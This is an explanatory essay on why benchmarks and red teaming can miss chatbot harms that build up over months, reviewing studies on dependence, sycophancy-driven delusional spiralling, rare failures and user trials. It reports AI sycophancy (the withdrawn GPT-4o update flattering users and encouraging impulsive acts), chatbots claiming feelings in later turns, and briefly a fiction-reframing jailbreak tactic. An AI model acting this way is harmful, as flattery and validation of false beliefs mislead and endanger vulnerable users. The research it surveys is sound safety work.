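# Testing AI models for harms that build up over weeks and months of use

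## What are the usual safety tests, and what harms come from long use?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue whatever a user types (the prompt). The companies that develop these models test them for safety before release and often afterwards. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with scored answers, and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model behave badly.

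Both kinds of test assess what a model writes. Some of the harms that people attribute to chatbots are changes in the user, who may come to depend on a chatbot for comfort, lose a skill, or become more convinced of a false belief. These changes may take weeks or months. Since about 2023, researchers have asked whether the usual tests can detect them, and what else could.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

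A developer who wants to know how often a model gets medical facts wrong might use a benchmark of a thousand questions with known answers. A program sends each question to the model, compares the reply with the known answer and reports the share that match. Anyone can run the same questions on a later model, or on a competitor's, and compare the scores. The test costs little and needs no human subjects.

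Red teaming is less orderly than asking a fixed list of questions. A tester might ask for instructions for making a poison. If the model refuses, the tester might ask for a scene in a novel in which a chemist explains the recipe to an apprentice, and keep varying the approach until the model complies or the tester runs out of ideas. Other language models can also do the probing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, point out that open-ended probing sometimes finds failures nobody expected, which a fixed list rarely does.

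These methods suit toxic text, dangerous instructions and factual errors, because a reader can usually recognize them in a reply without knowing who asked or what that person did next.

Developers compare test results with a threshold when deciding whether to release a model. As Weidinger and colleagues describe the process, evaluators pick a risk, decide how to measure it, measure it, and judge the result against some standard of "safe enough". If the model falls short, the developer can train it further, filter its output, restrict access or hold it back. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two 2023 company documents that propose using test results in this way to guard against misuse and catastrophic risks. The decision always depends on judgment as well as the test result,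 because people have to choose what to measure and how much of it is too much.

How meaningful a safety test's score is depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotyping that checked which words a model associates with each other. Some of the word pairs were harmful, but others, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were innocuous, so it was unclear how the total score related to stereotyping. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-technology conferences, states more generally that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

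Ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble real use. A contractor who is paid to chat with a model for an hour under observation is in a different situation from a teenager who opens the same app alone in bed every night. Ecological validity is separate from whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. The medical benchmark above, for example, might measure factual accuracy very well without resembling how anyone actually uses a chatbot.

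### From one reply to months of use

A reply is one response to one prompt, and a conversation is a series of prompts and replies that build on each other. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period in which a person converses with a chatbot. A conversation can span several sessions, for example when the person returns to it the next morning. Months of use consist of many sessions, and between them the person sleeps, works, argues with people and changes their mind. Some chatbots store details about the user and carry them into the next session.

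A single-turn test judges one reply to one prompt, and a multi-turn test judges a whole conversation. A multi-turn test may still not cover long-term use. Mitchell and colleagues observe that most conversation datasets come from single sessions, however many turns they contain.

They illustrate the difference with a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions come in one conversation, the user may simply be exploring the topic. If they come once a week over ten weekly sessions, they may point to a more serious pattern, even though the amount of text is about the same. This is an illustration, not a finding, and a clinician might worry more about ten mentions in one evening. Still, a test that covers only the text of one session cannot distinguish a passing mood from one that has recurred for ten weeks.

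### How many people use chatbots this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day, including 4% who say they use them almost constantly. Daily use is much more common among adults under 50, at 31% for ages 18 to 29 and 34% for ages 30 to 49, compared with 19% for ages 50 to 64 and 7% for ages 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*, 2026).

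Emotional use is rarer. One in ten US adults, or a fifth of chatbot users, uses chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five uses them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The share of teenagers who do so is close to that of all adults, according to the news report *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*.

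Other surveys report much higher figures, mostly because they cover more uses. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, finds that 27% of internet-using US adults had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven personal or social purposes, the most common being to amuse themselves. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a George Mason University survey of 507 people from December 2025, in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Pew's 10% is the safest figure for emotional support, because its sample is ten times as large as George Mason's and its question is narrow.

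More than half of the 27% in the Elon survey said their relationship with the chatbot had lasted a year or longer. When Pew asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt their happiness, 74% said neither, 16% said they help and 9% said they hurt. This is somewhat reassuring, but people are not always good judges of slow changes in themselves.

### Four classes of long-term effect

An interaction harm comes from repeated exchanges between a person and a model rather than from a single bad reply, so each reply may be acceptable on its own. Mitchell and colleagues list ten long-term effects in four classes (socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic and clinical) and explain why each takes time to appear.

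Socio-affective effects concern feelings and relationships. People form bonds with a chatbot, and the bonds strengthen as it stores more of their past conversations and its replies become more personal. A bond can turn into emotional dependence, which means relying on a model for emotional support so much that it causes distress or displaces other support. Researchers usually measure this with questionnaires. One respondent to the Elon survey described living in isolation because of health conditions and relying on AI "to fulfill my social needs". That sentence alone doesn't show whether the person had lost other company or found the only company available. In *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the podcast Harvard Thinking, the researcher Julian De Freitas said that people in his studies felt less lonely after talking with a caring chatbot but started the next day as lonely as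 before. He thought the relief was worth celebrating, while Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard and MIT, took the same finding as a sign of an addictive technology.

Cognitive effects concern skills and judgement. For example, a junior programmer might hand every error message to a model and get a correct fix each time. A benchmark would give every reply full marks, but a year later the programmer might be unable to find a bug unaided. Mitchell and colleagues explain that a skill wastes away through lack of practice, so the loss is invisible within any one session. They cite studies of satellite navigation from 2007 and 2008, which suggest that people who leave the route to a device get worse at finding their way. They also count misjudged trust as a cognitive effect, because people may come to overestimate a model's competence as they get used to it.

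The epistemic class covers harms to what people believe and want. The most discussed is the reinforcement of delusions, in which sycophancy plays a large part. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. If someone suspects that a television presenter is sending them coded messages, a model may well respond with care and suggest other explanations in a brief exchange. Mitchell and colleagues hold that the risk rises as context accumulates, so after weeks of talk on the subject the model may agree with the same claim, which encourages the next one. In the Elon survey, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% said that it at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. The second figure is a self-report about a vague feeling, not a rate of delusion. The class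 also includes slower changes, such as drift in a person's political views or goals.

Clinical effects are mental health problems that chatbot use causes or worsens, and compulsive use that the person struggles to control. The cases that drew the most public attention are in this category. According to the news report on teenagers, lawsuits against Character.AI concern two teenagers who killed themselves after prolonged conversations with the company's chatbots. The claims in a lawsuit are allegations, and the order of events does not show what caused the deaths. The cases are relevant here partly because the conversations were prolonged.

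The boundaries between the classes are loose. A psychiatrist would probably classify delusions as clinical, whereas Mitchell and colleagues classify them as epistemic. The list is also not evidence that any of these effects is common.

To detect harms that build up over time, researchers need a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or longer. It can be a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition. For example, half the volunteers might talk to a warm, chatty version of a model for four weeks and half to a neutral one, and both groups would fill in a loneliness questionnaire before and after. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how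 widely individuals differ. If the averages differ by 2 points and the standard deviation is 10, *d* is 0.2.

An observational study records what people do without intervening. It can show that heavy use and loneliness are correlated, but seldom which one causes the other. Many such studies use chat logs, which are records of real conversations that providers keep or users donate. When an experiment on people would be too slow or too dangerous, researchers can use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person talking to the model under test. The most convenient tool would be a proxy test, a test of model behaviour that is easy to run and whose score has been shown to predict an effect on people.

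### How the question arose

In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that safety evaluation should cover three layers: capability, human interaction, and systemic impact. In their example of misinformation, capability tests measure how likely a model is to produce false statements. Tests of human interaction examine whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the application labels its content. Tests of systemic impact examine effects on whole societies, such as a loss of trust in shared media. The researchers would keep the usual capability tests, which they call critical but insufficient, and they regard a fault found there as an early warning of harm at the later layers.

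They also collected every evaluation of social and ethical risks known to them up to 10 October 2023. Nearly all of these tested the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction were rare. They discussed time only briefly, noting that some effects may appear only after prolonged use and mentioning a hypothesis that isolation from overuse would show up between a person's sessions, not during them.

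In May 2024 Ibrahim and three colleagues, one of them at OpenAI, worked out the middle layer in more detail. They defined a human interaction evaluation as an assessment of the process or outcome of a person engaging with a model, where the person is a subject of the study and doesn't just write prompts or grade answers. They added that testing the model alone can also overstate harm, because a model that produces falsehoods on a benchmark may do little damage if its users notice and reject them. Most of the 21 existing studies they reviewed had people read a model's output or hold an exploratory conversation with it, and few had chosen participants to represent a particular population.

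The discussion stayed largely among researchers until the lawsuits of 2024 and 2025 brought it to the public and to regulators. Character.AI closed its chatbots to users under 18. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for sycophancy, and people who had come to rely on it for emotional support protested.

By August 2026, when Mitchell and colleagues published their list, longitudinal research on chatbots was an active field, but mainly in psychology and human-computer interaction research. They wrote for the people who build and evaluate language models, who in their view still lacked measures of how users change, conversation data collected over long periods, and training methods that take either into account.

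## Why might a model pass every test and still harm someone over months?

In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) develop their 2024 paper into a more detailed argument about what the usual tests miss. They argue that most tests judge single replies, assume one kind of user, and measure what a model writes but not how it affects the reader. These are criticisms of how people build tests now. Even if they are all correct, they don't show that benchmarks and red teaming are unable to detect slow harms, which is a separate claim.

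### Three shortcomings

A comforting reply is harder to judge on its own than a toxic one, because any harm in it may depend on the many comforting replies before it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite reviews which found that most safety evaluations score individual replies to prompts written by researchers. Tests with several turns are scarcer, and most assume that the user is malicious. Someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a model usually has no bad intentions, so the model's record with malicious users is weak evidence about how it treats that person.

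A test that uses the same fixed set of prompts to represent every user can also miss harms that depend on who the user is. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models changed how often they refused dangerous requests depending on who seemed to be asking, and replied more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. They suspect that a user's mood and whether the user treats the chatbot as a friend or a tool also matter.

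*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the safety of a model's reply depends on the user. The study put health and money questions, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of each reply on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular one, whose profile came from someone with professional experience in health care or financial advice. When o3 rated the replies without a profile, they scored about 5 ("safe"). With a profile, the same replies scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap.

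The researchers call the study exploratory and did not formally validate the ratings against human judgments. A model may give harsher ratings just because it has read about someone's debts and isolation. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size.

The most fundamental complaint is that the tests don't measure effects on people. Software can detect manipulative language in a reply, but finding out whether it changed anyone's decision requires studying the reader. Similarly, a score that measures warmth well may be a poor measure of whether the warmth made anyone dependent, which is a problem of construct validity. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure people's beliefs, decisions, moods and dependence, and establish that the model's behaviour caused any change.

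### Compositional and emergent harm

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that a single-turn test can miss. Harm is compositional when each reply looks harmless but repeating the same pattern has a harmful cumulative effect. It is emergent when the harmful behaviour appears only after several turns. For example, a chatbot might deny having feelings in its first reply but say by its thirtieth that it missed the user. In an earlier experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, models' claims to have emotions or a relationship with the user appeared disproportionately in later turns.

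A tester who continues a conversation long enough can find emergent harm, because at least one reply is bad, but purely compositional harm involves no bad reply. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Affective AI Safety* that reviewers cannot necessarily detect emotional harms in any single output. They also treat long-term harm as different in kind from harm within a conversation, because it can change what a person expects from other people without the person noticing. If they are right, asking users whether they have changed won't always reveal the harm either.

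### Rare failures are a separate problem

Long use also exposes people to rare failures that a test is likely to miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 10,000 replies, at random. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts produces no dangerous reply is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Someone who receives 50 replies a day for 180 days receives 9,000 replies, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%.

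The 59% assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful, since some subjects cause more failures than others. Suppose one user in ten gets all the failures because of what they talk about. The overall rate is still one in 10,000, but the rate for those users is one in 1,000. Over six months, each of them can expect about nine dangerous replies and is almost certain to get at least one, while the other nine in ten users get none. The share of people affected drops from 59% to 10%, but those people are much worse off.

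The tester could solve this problem by using more prompts, since about 30,000 would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Other methods need fewer prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad reply, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small set to the riskiest in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were correct to within a factor of ten.

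In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing a request only once can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When they took one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one. To avoid drawing so many samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration mathematically. This let them estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Innocuous rephrasings sometimes shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a tester still needs many versions of each question.

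### When no reply fails

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and says nothing prohibited. Over many sessions it keeps confirming the same account, and the person finds it harder to consider any other. A tester could run a million such prompts and find no reply that fails. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens with every assistant.

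*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how this can happen. The user is perfectly rational and starts out undecided between a true view and a false one. In each round she voices one of the two, with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot draws two facts at random from a world in which three in five facts support the true view and the rest support the false one. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot reports a fact that supports what she just said whenever it has drawn one. She assumes the fact was chosen at random and updates her belief.

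An impartial chatbot would show her a misleading fact 40% of the time. If the chatbot is always sycophantic and she has just voiced the false view, it shows her a misleading fact whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she has voiced the true view, it shows her a misleading fact only when both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). While she is undecided, these rates average 40%, so at first the sycophantic chatbot misleads her no more often than the impartial one.

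But each misleading fact multiplies the odds she gives the false view by 1.5, which makes her more likely to voice that view in the next round. Once her confidence in it passes about 71%, most of what she hears is misleading. Hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones is enough to take her past that point, and hearing twelve more makes her 99% sure.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false view. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot but significantly more common with a truthful chatbot that was sycophantic in just one round in ten. A chatbot that could also invent facts misled users more often. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Among warned users, the truthful sycophantic chatbot was more effective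 at misleading them than the one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that a biased choice of true facts is harder to notice.

The study uses a simulated user, not real people. She hears only from the chatbot for a hundred rounds, while real people also have friends and newspapers, and reason less well than she does. The study shows that such a spiral is possible even if every reply would pass a fact-check, but it doesn't show how often this happens to real people.

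A tester could find traces of the problem in single replies by asking the same question twice, once as a user who leans towards each view, and comparing the facts in the replies. Over a few hundred such pairs, the chatbot's bias would be obvious even though each reply was true. Ibrahim and colleagues are right that a tester who examines one prompt and one reply will miss compositional harm, and adding prompts doesn't help if the tester still scores each reply separately for accuracy. A benchmark that compares replies with each other might detect it. The comparison still wouldn't show how much bias a real person can tolerate.

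### Ten signs of distress

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one session or once a week for ten weeks. In a single-turn test, each mention might get a kind reply and a suggestion to talk to someone, and a tester would reasonably pass all ten. But the model may be failing the user if it gives the tenth weekly mention the same reply as the first.

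Mitchell and colleagues worry that models may judge how much time has passed by the amount of text, and they cite research in which models reasoned poorly about time even when given exact dates. A model with this weakness might treat ten weeks of low mood as one long chat. A chatbot that stores nothing between sessions has a different problem. Even if its underlying model handles dates well, it processes each week's mention of low mood as if it were the first.

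Single-session tests miss harm that builds up over months, but a tester could simulate months of use without involving patients. They could write ten short sessions dated a week apart, load them into the chatbot's memory, and give another copy the same ten messages as a single session. A clinician could then compare the two final replies and judge whether the difference was appropriate.

That test would cover the chatbot's response, but it wouldn't show whether the person was getting worse or whether the chatbot had contributed. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. If the person stops mentioning a symptom in week eleven, they may have recovered, or they may have given up on telling the chatbot.

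### The case for the usual tests

A great advantage of benchmarks and red teaming is that developers can use them before release, when they can still change the model. A six-month study of users can't start until there is a model to use, and many people may already have been exposed to any harm by the time it finishes. The usual tests also take few enough resources to repeat after every change to a model. Li and colleagues criticize relying on such tests alone, but grant that the tests often have a clear target and a repeatable way of scoring. They add that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and to assign to a team.

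These tests probably prevent some slow harm too. A delusion may grow over months, but the chatbot replies that reinforce it may be plainly bad, such as agreeing that the neighbours are transmitting thoughts, and ordinary testing can find those. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that could not state falsehoods led fewer users astray, so even a benchmark of factual accuracy is relevant to long conversations.

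The usual methods can also use conversations longer than one turn and users who aren't malicious. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks, simulates conversations with users whose goals are innocent throughout. *CompanionSafe* (2026) has one model play a user with a written personality while another plays the companion, in 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths from one to seven turns. It instructs the simulated users to press on particular weak points, which is close to asking a red team to play a vulnerable person.

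Longer tests find failures that emerge as a conversation continues. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies fell as a simulated user persisted, in conversations of up to 101 messages. This doesn't happen to every model. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, commercial models kept high scores over three turns while specialized medical models got worse, although three turns is a short conversation.

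A defender can also object that the argument so far shows how tests could miss harm but gives no reason to think there is much to miss. Li and colleagues partly agree. They point out that advice is often meant to change people, and that studies of companion chatbots have reported short-lived reductions in loneliness. A test that counted every growing attachment as a failure would count some benefits as failures. Anyone who claims that a chatbot causes gradual harm has to name the bad outcome and produce evidence for it.

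### What no test of replies could catch

Emergent failure and the assumption of a single kind of user are mostly problems with current practice. Testers can lengthen conversations and vary the users, although each added profile and turn raises the cost, and Kempermann and colleagues say this remains difficult at scale. Testers can also partly fix compositional harm by scoring patterns across many replies. But a simulated conversation of a hundred turns doesn't include the months in which a real user might lose a job or stop phoning a sister.

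Even with all of these improvements, tests that score only the text can't measure the assistant's effects on the user. Two people could have identical chat logs over six months, even if one made new friends in that time and the other withdrew from everyone, as long as neither mentioned it. These tests would give both cases the same score. Even a tester who knew about the withdrawal couldn't tell from the text what caused it. As Li and colleagues point out, the assistant may have contributed to the user's isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. Separating these possibilities requires a longitudinal study with a suitable comparison group.

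Clean test results support a claim about a model's replies, but not the claim that months of use are safe. Li and colleagues think this is true even of tests with several turns if the tester labels only the final answer.

This limit applies to discovering a harm and is less severe when testing for one that researchers already understand. Doctors can use blood pressure to judge a patient's risk of stroke because studies that followed patients for years showed that it predicts strokes. Ibrahim and colleagues allow for similar proxy tests of chatbots once experiments on people have linked a behaviour to an effect. Such a test would still poorly predict the effect on individuals if the same warm reply helps one lonely person and makes another withdraw further.

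## Have test results been compared with what happens when people use the model?

A few studies have directly compared test scores with results from real users, mostly on medical advice, exam questions and laboratory work. None of these studies followed people through months of personal use. They address the simpler question of whether a model's performance on its own predicts the result once a person is asking the questions, and often it doesn't.

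### Medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

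Each participant read one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

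When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group, who mostly searched the web, did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action and better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, that would mean just under half of the control group's did.

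In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were right, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

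The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to be right. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone gave a single answer, and the gap was much smaller. For Llama 3, it was not statistically significant.

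Bean and colleagues also checked whether a developer could have predicted these results without recruiting anyone. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's scores with those of the people who had used it. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The scores were largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark would not have helped a developer predict which scenarios would go badly.

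Simulated users were not much better as predictors. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play the patient and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, outperforming real people on both. They also varied too little. Each combination of model and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never. Their scores for choosing an action were weakly related to those of real people, and their scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios. The study also tested only one way of simulating a patient, so a better simulation might still predict how real people do.

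The trial has other limits. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and describe it worse. The models are also old, and although the researchers expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, they think it's unclear whether people would do better with them.

The trial is good evidence that a high score on medical knowledge doesn't guarantee good results for the public. But the failures happened within a single conversation and involved misunderstanding rather than dependence or distorted beliefs.

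### Exam questions

A benchmark's format can account for part of the gap. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on the questions alone, then paid online workers to answer the same questions while chatting with one of the two models. The workers earned ten cents for each correct answer, which gave them some incentive to try.

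Many benchmarks require a model to answer with a single letter. Scores from that format differed from the accuracy of people working with the model by 21 percentage points on average. The average difference fell to 10 points when the model was given the question and answer options without further instructions and replied freely, with GPT-4o extracting the answer from the reply. About half of the difference therefore came from the artificial test format, and changing the format required no human participants.

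Chang and colleagues found that, across individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. They calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if the two kinds of accuracy had differed only by chance. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B when each model worked alone, but less than 10 points higher when each worked with a user.

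The conversations suggest two reasons. Users' questions were often less clear than the benchmark's, which lowered accuracy. Users also noticed some of the model's mistakes, which raised accuracy, and this helped the weaker model more because it made more mistakes. A developer who replaces a weak model with a strong one may therefore see much less improvement in use than the benchmark scores suggest. The same could be true of safety scores, though this experiment didn't test that.

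### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the medical trial, the tests overstated how much a model would help people. The same error in a test for dangerous help would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Models do better than experts on some written biology tests, and researchers and governments worry that the models could help untrained people learn skills that can be misused.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attended four-hour sessions for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with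 the models' safety classifiers turned off.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had predicted that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help.

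However, only nine people succeeded in total, too few to show that the models made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers estimate that with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

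After seeing how few people had finished, they also decided to pool the results of all five tasks. The pooled results suggest that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and novices.

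Results were different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with a model often did about as well as the model alone, or better. So people using a model don't always do worse than the model alone, as participants in the medical trial did. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that some of the difficulty there came from the physical work, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But the two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

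The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and people might do better with newer models or more practice at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An expert with bad intentions could also get more from a model than an inexperienced undergraduate. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that scores on written biology tests may have overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners do practical work.

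This comparison lasted longer than the others. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. A survey in the second week alone would have missed this. Still, we can infer little from eight weeks of supervised laboratory work about someone who talks to a chatbot at home for company.

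### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of the company's tests, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes those tests. Benchmarks covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff chatted with the model at length to judge how it behaved. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who were given the new version with those of other users.

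The benchmark results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the measurements and released the update. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process tested for neither.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI later said launching the update was "the wrong call".

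OpenAI traced the problem partly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it also relied on users' preferences. People who reward flattery when they rate replies will probably also prefer a flattering model in a comparison.

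*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to the new version every day. Returning users may often be a sign that ChatGPT is useful, as OpenAI believes, but people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also come back every day. A count of daily visits can't distinguish the two, even though it comes from actual use of the product.

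OpenAI had no sycophancy benchmark in its release process, so the episode doesn't prove that benchmarks can't detect sycophancy, though it is sometimes taken that way. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. A test of that kind might have caught the problem. The episode does show that a model can do well on many tests and still have a problem that none of them measures.

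OpenAI's sycophancy benchmark roughly predicted how much less sycophantic GPT-5 would be than GPT-4o in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's account of its safety testing, gives sycophancy scores for replies to a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic. The score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. When the company sampled replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users.

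That is probably the best evidence here for the usual tests, although it comes only from OpenAI, which compared two of its own models and calls the figures from real traffic preliminary. It also concerns only what the models wrote, not any effect on users.

The testers' impressions turned out to be right, but they are also hard to judge from one episode. OpenAI has not said how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that proves harmless. It still promised to give such impressions more weight and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, for some updates, a trial phase for volunteers.

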